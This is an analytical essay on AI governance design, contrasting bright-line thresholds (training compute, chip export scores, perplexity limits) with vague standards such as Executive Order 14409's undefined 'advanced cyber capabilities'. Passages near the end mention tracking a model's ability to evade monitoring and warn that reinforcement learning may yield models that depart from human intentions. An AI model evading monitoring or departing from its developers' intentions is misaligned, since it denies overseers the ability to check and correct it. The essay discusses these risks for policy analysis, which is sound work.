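# Vague Standards and Bright Lines in AI Governance: Evasion, Enforcement and Durability

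## Rules, standards and who gets to interpret them

Legislators who want people to drive safely can forbid driving faster than 100 km/h or require everyone to drive reasonably. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably a standard, and they have argued for decades about when to use each. The same choice has come up in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the laws, government orders and company policies meant to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes a set of duties once a company trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which an engineer can count. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, concerns models with "advanced cyber capabilities",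 so somebody has to decide which models qualify.

A bright-line rule has a trigger that is fixed in advance and that other people can check with little judgement. Often the trigger is a threshold, the value at which a duty begins. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, under which whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they drove faster than 65. A standard states the requirement in general terms, and its content stays open until someone applies it to a case. If the law requires people to drive "no faster than is reasonable", a court must consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the road before it can tell a driver what the limit was.

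Rules and standards differ partly in timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1992) built an economic theory of the costs of each on this difference in *Rules Versus Standards*. With AI, the period between the two is long and expensive. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, but nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until training is over. A company therefore knows whether a threshold in operations applies to it when it plans the run, but may not learn whether a capability standard does until it has paid for the model.

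Few real requirements are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum and describes how a requirement can move along it. A speed limit is still a rule, though a less pure one, if judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it becomes a standard, even though it still specifies a number. Precedent can move a standard towards a rule. A duty to let out only "habitable" flats is a standard, but once one court has held that a flat without heating is uninhabitable and later courts follow that decision, landlords have a narrow, definite rule about heating. This depends on people being able to read the earlier decisions, and in AI policy they may not be able to.

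Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the spectrum to AI in *From Principles to Rules*, using "principles" for what legal scholars call "standards". Their example of a principle is that AI systems "should be safe and secure". Their example of a rule is a requirement to fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. They expect the right degree of precision to differ between requirements. Precision varies even within a single statute. The California Legislature set an exact number of operations, but in the same chapter it forbade developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and a court will have to decide what counts as material.

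Discretion is the power of an official or a company to choose among several permitted readings or actions. Standards create a good deal of it. Precise rules remove most of the choice about what the words mean, but they leave the choice about what to do. A police officer can still wave on a driver doing 103 km/h, and California's Attorney General can decline to sue a company that has plainly broken the statute.

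### Frontier models and the numbers that stand in for risk

Most of the rules and standards at issue apply to frontier models, which Schuett and colleagues describe as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a developer reading the phrase in a statute could not be sure whether it applied. The California Legislature therefore defined a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Engineers call this total the model's training compute and measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations). The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have combined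 annual revenue above $500 million.

The executive order uses its own term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. The two categories have similar names, but a model could belong to either without belonging to the other.

Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measurable proxy for the risk they care about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for a proxy, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk, and warns that definitions with several such layers are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. Lawmakers accept this because the alternatives are harder to measure. Capability tests for general-purpose models are difficult to build well, and tests of risk are at an even earlier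 stage, while a company can predict the number of operations and an outsider can in principle verify it.

A rule that relies on a proxy for harm will misclassify some cases. It is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with a town that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after ten at night. A reveller who cares only about his own evening will play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, inches from a sleeping neighbour, without breaking the rule. His example of over-inclusion is a regulation requiring every manufacturer of some product to install a particular safety device. A manufacturer whose design makes the device useless must pay for it anyway. In AI, a compute threshold is over-inclusive when it covers a large model that poses no special danger, and under-inclusive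 when a dangerous model falls below it. The second error becomes more likely as better algorithms get more capability out of each operation.

The reveller has read the rule and planned his evening to exploit the gap in it. A legal term for this is creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A ban on "unreasonable noise" would have caught him. This is the usual argument for standards, and it works only if someone other than the reveller decides what is unreasonable.

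### Vague, secret, discretionary and voluntary

Critics of AI policy often call a measure vague when they are objecting to something else. They tend to conflate four properties, perhaps because Executive Order 14409 has all of them.

A text is vague when it does not settle whether it applies to a given case. The order's phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" is vague in this sense, because someone could read the whole order and have full access to a model and still not know whether the model was covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

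A criterion is secret when it exists but the public cannot read it. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models and setting the threshold. That threshold might be exact, such as a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Officials with clearance would then be applying a rule, though everyone else would experience it as a standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also notes that the government may be able to widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling anyone. Companies could hardly learn what the threshold means from past cases, as landlords did with heating, unless officials chose to share their assessments.

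A decision is discretionary when someone is free to choose. Under the order, developers and the government can together select "trusted partners" who get early access to a covered model. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting them. The selection is therefore discretionary rather than strictly vague, since there are no criteria to interpret.

A measure is voluntary when no law requires anyone to follow it. The main examples in AI are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a stated level of a capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company will apply stated protections. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies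 jointly promised to set such thresholds at the point where severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, which left much room to interpret both "intolerable" and "mitigated". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve of these companies that had published frameworks by late 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have since chosen their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

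A policy can have any of these properties without the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and describes it as voluntary. Parts of it are fairly precise. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other possibilities, its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. Other parts are open to interpretation. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's "plain meaning", for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no number. California's statute defines the same term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed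 kinds.

Keeping the properties apart also makes it easier to match each complaint with a remedy. Publishing the classified threshold would end the secrecy, but the threshold would still be vague if it were loosely worded. Similarly, if a legislature made every company framework compulsory, the frameworks would be no clearer than before.

### Who fills the gap

When a driver and a police officer disagree about what speed was reasonable, a court decides. People tolerate "reasonable" in traffic law, and in much other law, largely because a court has the final say rather than either party. In AI governance, who has the final say over a vague text depends on who wrote it. The table gives one example of each arrangement: the California statute, the executive order and Anthropic's policy.

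| Design | Who writes it | Who interprets it | Who can punish | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with a number (California) | The state legislature | The developer counts its own operations first; a court decides if there is a lawsuit | Only the Attorney General, by suing for up to $1 million per violation | The legislature; a state department may only recommend new definitions |
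| Executive standard (Order 14409) | The President | The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials | Nobody, under the order itself | The President; agencies maintain the classified threshold |
| Company commitment (Anthropic) | The company | A company officer; the chief executive joins in judging whether a risk assessment is adequate | Nobody outside the company, unless a statute gives the document legal force | The company's board, on a proposal from the chief executive and that officer |

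The California row would have looked different under an earlier version of the bill, which let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents. They chose to keep control of the number, but must pass a new law to update it. In the executive row, the government interprets the text and the developer is the party under review. In the company row, the same organisation appears in nearly every cell.

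This leads to an argument that vagueness has opposite effects depending on who interprets the standard. When an official interprets it, vagueness closes loopholes. For example, a developer might train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations and find that it is extremely good at breaking into computer networks. California's duties for frontier models would not apply to that model. The Director of the National Security Agency could still designate it for its "advanced cyber capabilities", and the developer could not prevent this by using fewer operations.

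The same vagueness creates loopholes when the party bound by a standard also interprets it, even in good faith. Korobkin reviews research on self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people read the same description of a lawsuit; those assigned to play the plaintiff thought the facts favoured the plaintiff, and those assigned to play the defendant thought the reverse. Korobkin suggests that drivers will likewise tend to believe their own speed is reasonable. A court can correct the driver, but a company that has promised to consider a pause "as appropriate" decides for itself, under commercial pressure, what is appropriate. Stelling and colleagues find that most of the frameworks they examined use such phrases at important points, including the decision to stop development, and conclude that outsiders have trouble determining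 whether companies have kept their commitments.

Officials with the discretion to close a loophole can also choose to leave it open, or use a standard's vague wording for unrelated purposes. Korobkin acknowledges that adjudicators may have personal agendas, and adds that mistakes in applying a rule are easier to spot, and so to reverse on appeal, than mistakes in applying a standard. Even a broad standard does not reach developers who opt out. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline to take part in the order's voluntary review, and a designation that imposes no duty does little to close those gaps.

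There is a real case for letting developers interpret their own commitments, because they know their models best and the science is unsettled. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for its flexible wording, saying it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Its policy includes some outside checks, including a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were sound. Anthropic also concedes that developers may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

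Schuett and colleagues reach a similar division of labour from the regulator's side. They favour starting with broad principles because they consider safety practices immature and developers best placed to improve them. But they also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so their recommendation includes close oversight by regulators and third parties. The developer would propose what "safe" requires in a given case, and an outside overseer would have the authority to disagree.

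## How numerical thresholds work and how they are avoided

An engineer can estimate with one multiplication whether a planned model will cross California's threshold. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, approximated the training compute C of a language model as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 counts what the computer does with each parameter for each token. It performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

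Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 16 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% below California's threshold of 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, and the statute applies. The two models would be nearly indistinguishable in use. The extra trillion tokens would reduce the model's prediction error by less than 0.1%, extrapolating from the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022).

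Legislators accept this arbitrariness because the number is convenient. The developer picks N and D before training begins, and an inspector can later check the reported total against the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used for training, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or almost four months on 25,000 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs around $140 million. A developer would not spend that much by accident, and most universities and small companies could not afford it.

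More compute also tends to produce more capable models, though not smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and recommends using a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model.

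The operation count can be disputed to some extent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its V3 model (2024) with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 6 × 10^25 operations with the full parameter count and 3.3 × 10^24 with the active one. The smaller figure is the right one because the Californian statute counts operations, and inactive parameters add none.

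Recomputation is a harder case. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The 16-trillion-token model would then take 1.28 × 10^26 operations and cross the threshold, although the finished model would be the same. California's legislature set the threshold without specifying how to count operations, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

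### What US laws count

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A law that followed this convention would leave out the compute the developer used on the model afterwards. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) counts that later compute too, including compute used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute on a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

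The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model (training a new model on an existing one's outputs) for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold, and from January 2027 its main duties will fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315, whose audit requirement also applies to large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

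These laws leave some doubt about models that one company builds on another's. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had an explicit rule for them. As Pistillo and colleagues set out, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning alone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it counted as a derivative of the original.

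### Ways under the threshold

The simplest way to avoid a numerical threshold is to stay just below it. The developer in the example above could drop 400 billion of its 17 trillion tokens and escape the statute with almost no loss of quality. No drafting can prevent this, because developers can lawfully stay below any threshold, and lowering it only changes where they have a reason to stop.

A developer could also shift compute from pre-training to later training. Later training was a small part of the total when most thresholds were developed, but that has changed. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale". California's SB 53 counts compute used in later training, so this shift does not help a developer stay below the law's threshold.

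None of the state laws counts the compute used at inference, when a finished model answers a question, although many models give better answers if they can reason for longer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the inference compute of a popular model can add up to several orders of magnitude more than its training compute. The total depends on how many people use the model, so counting it would remove one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is that the developer can know the figure in advance.

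Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so a small training run can benefit from a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its R1 reasoning model, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. A count of the student's training operations leaves out those used to train the teacher. The New York bill of 2025 addressed this gap directly. SB 53 addresses it only in part, because a company that trains both models is still a frontier developer on account of the teacher, but another developer that distils the teacher may not be one. The EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, at least counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

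Finally, several companies could divide the work. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, but it has no matching provision for their operations. If these two companies were under common control, a court would have to decide whether to treat them as a single developer.

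All of this is prediction, since no developer is publicly known to have shaped a training run to stay below 10^26. Companies use reinforcement learning, long reasoning and distillation heavily, but they have commercial reasons to do so regardless of the law. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to detect, because laboratories generally keep their compute figures secret from competitors. The incentive to avoid the threshold is also weak for now, because companies above it mostly face obligations to publish and report.

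### Nvidia and the export controls

Export controls on chips gave a company a much stronger incentive to avoid a threshold, and the avoidance is well documented. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

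About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the data rate cut to 400. The company told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the newer H100. The resulting H800 had more than three times the rule's processing threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it freely because the rule restricted only chips that reached both the processing and data-rate thresholds.

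| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data rate (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that partly compensated for the slower connections between the chips.

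In October 2023 BIS removed the data rate from the test, so that a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also introduced a measure of performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. The new controls began at 2,400 for a chip of that density.

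By then officials had begun to respond with discretion as well as better thresholds. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to make it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The department did not control the H20 until April 2025, when it sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, a notice that exporting the chip now required a licence.

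Neither redrafting covered the use of chips without importing them. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia hardware in another country's data centre, and only data crossed the Chinese border. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This route therefore stayed open for about four years after the first controls. It seems to have been valuable. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely.

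Nvidia broke no rule by designing the A800, H800 and H20, unlike those who smuggle banned chips. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied the same kind of legal avoidance among British companies in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), and their work made "creative compliance" a common term. Company law required a group to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts and defined a subsidiary by share ownership and control of the board. Companies' advisers designed firms that the parent controlled in practice but that fell just outside this definition, and put the borrowing there. Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one that included firms under a parent's "dominant influence".

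McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broad wording would prevent avoidance. Companies facing an open standard press for guidance about what is safe, and each piece of guidance gives their advisers a precise limit to work around. Raimondo's warning invited the same reaction, since a chip designer told to respect the spirit of an export control is likely to ask how fast a chip may be.

The chip controls show how a regulated company responds when a numerical threshold cuts it off from a large market. They are weaker evidence of how developers will respond to training thresholds that mostly trigger disclosure requirements. A developer that reduced its training compute to stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would avoid some paperwork but risk its reputation. Nvidia's conduct would be a much better guide if a legislature attached a ban or a long delay to the same threshold.

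### When the number misses by itself

A threshold can also fail when no one is trying to avoid it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, describes how lawmakers write a rule in terms of a proxy, and careless drafting or a change in technology then separates the proxy from the rule's purpose. People can then comply with the rule as written without achieving what lawmakers wanted.

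The clearest example in AI became public in December 2026, when McCandlish, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss powerful models. The figures include post-training, so these models would fall below the threshold even under California's broader way of counting. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another user noted that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

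Anthropic does not appear to have been trying to avoid the statute. It had supported SB 53, calling 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Lowering the threshold reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and so help the best-funded laboratories. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the proposed figure. McCandlish's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for Anthropic. Sacks's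 concern about smaller developers is stronger, but it depends on whether the law also sets a minimum developer size, as Anthropic's proposal does.

### Regulating the company

If the size of a training run is an unreliable guide, a legislature might regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies based on their overall scale, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law would then regulate how each company manages risk across its operations.

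Besides avoidance, they argue that many dangers come from what a developer does around a model, including how it protects the model's parameters from theft, how it uses unreleased systems internally, and whether employees can raise concerns. A law that applies to one model at a time is poorly suited to regulating these activities. A company-wide trigger also exempts a small firm that fine-tunes a very large model.

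Spending is harder to trim than a training run. To get from $1.1 billion to under $1 billion, a laboratory would have to give up chips or researchers that it needs to compete, whereas the developer in the earlier example gave up 2% of its data. The laboratory would also gain nothing by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, since both would be research spending. Distillation within the company would not change its status either.

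Companies would have other ways to avoid the threshold. Accountants would have to decide what counts as research and development. A company might book a cluster of chips as infrastructure for serving customers, use it for training at night, and argue about how to divide the cost. It could also place research in joint ventures or pay contractors to do it. The companies McBarnet and Whelan studied exploited the legal boundary of a corporate group, so the idea that entities are harder to manipulate than models should be treated with some caution. A clause on affiliates helps, and like the 1989 definition, it works better if it depends on actual control rather than shareholdings.

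The choice of financial measure matters as much. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 can miss a laboratory that has a lot of capital but no product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A test based on research spending would be more likely to catch such a company. Neither test covers a small outside group that cheaply distils a large developer's model, so a legislature still needs a trigger that applies to models for that case.

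Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is therefore probably harder to avoid on purpose, mainly because avoiding it would hurt the company's business. It is still a numerical proxy for risk, and better algorithms could eventually let a company with modest spending build something dangerous. SB 53 already combines both approaches, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds. The 2022 chip rule had the same structure, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of two values to avoid it. A law that applied to developers exceeding either threshold would leave fewer gaps but cover more harmless companies.

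### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and regards prediction as the source of most of a modern model's intelligence, which other training methods then harness. For a text of T tokens, log-perplexity is

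L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Developers use the same quantity in training and call it pre-training loss.

If a developer finds an algorithm that produces a better model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls but its compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an early reaction that called perplexity a better basis than compute because so much recent progress had come from efficiency.

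Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Models are approaching such values quickly. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a private test set taken from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these scores that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A laboratory that would have taken eleven months to cross a band 0.02 wide at the old rate now takes less than seven weeks.

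On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman included the idea in a broader proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They proposed a unit for a bright-line rule, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it.

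Scores also depend on how each developer divides text into tokens, because the formula averages over tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the log probabilities of its tokens sum to −90 for both. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the first company's model scores 0.69 and the second's scores 0.50. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any common limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The companies would also need a common test set that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could produce one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

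Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, such as training on data that worsens the score in a way that is difficult to undo. A company might also have ordinary technical reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token, which would make it unclear whether it was cheating.

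Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, perplexity does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a composite scale of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. On this point, perplexity is a worse basis for a rule than California's threshold, which includes the operations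 used for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could worsen its score at almost no cost by adjusting how it trains, without making the model weaker. The remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit would encourage companies to avoid it by using a more dangerous method than the one it restricts. That would be worse than Nvidia's workaround, because the A800 was no more dangerous than the A100.

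Larsen and colleagues accept much of this and support the proposal anyway. They expect outsiders to notice the crudest manipulation and hope that developers would then amend the standard, as BIS did with its chip rule. But they think pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would not hold for long. They also worry that a company could keep improving its algorithms without using them while the limit is in force, then advance very quickly once it broke the limit or the industry relaxed it.

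Kaplan's alternative is to track loss, a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it much harder to build a powerful model that looked weak on all four. But the last two have no agreed unit, so somebody would have to judge when a model had reached the limit.

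## The 2026 US executive order and its undefined standard

In June 2026 the US government assigned a judgement of this kind to its own officials. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software by itself, and the company had to decide on its own who should get access first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a government process for such models. The order is three pages long in the Federal Register, and section 3 contains nearly all of its provisions on frontier models.

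### What the clauses provide

Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. The agencies must use the process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They must also maintain the process, so they can move the threshold later. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

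The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the phrase means that the Director sets the threshold. Tech Policy Press reads it as giving the Director the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. The wording allows both readings, and the Director would be writing a rule under the first but may be applying a standard under the second.

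Section 3(b) directs the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The 30 days come before the partners' access, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit the time between the partners' access and public release.

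Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, has suggested in claiming that the order expressly forbids such a regime. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. They were hard to square with the order's spirit, but the department was relying on a different source of power.

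The administration may have given up little by including the disclaimer. An article on Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

Under Section 5(c), a common closing clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or rejected a hospital network as a trusted partner, neither the developer nor the hospital network could sue under the order. They would need to base a suit on another law that the officials had broken.

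The text also leaves these matters open:

- How advanced "advanced cyber capabilities" must be, and whether testers should measure a model alone or with hacking tools attached.
- Whether an updated version of a model counts as a new model.
- Who can be a trusted partner.
- How long officials may take to decide whether a model qualifies, or to agree on its partners.
- What officials may do if they find that a model is dangerous.
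- Whether a developer may use a covered model internally while the government reviews it.

### The case for leaving the standard open

Nvidia could design the H20 to fall just below the export-control limit because the Commerce Department had published it. A developer that wants to avoid the executive order has no such figure to design around, and cutting training compute would not exempt a capable model.

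Another advantage is that officials can respond to abilities that nobody predicted. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues this in the second half of Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Nguyen writes that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to an automated system with access to real infrastructure. Nguyen would therefore judge the whole system, including its data and surrounding software, and would review any state-of-the-art system that raised new or unresolved security or reliability problems. Nguyen also sees a drawback in reading the category too broadly, since few people have the skills to do the reviews.

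The order's wording supports only part of this argument. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not have "advanced cyber capabilities", however broadly the NSA interpreted the phrase.

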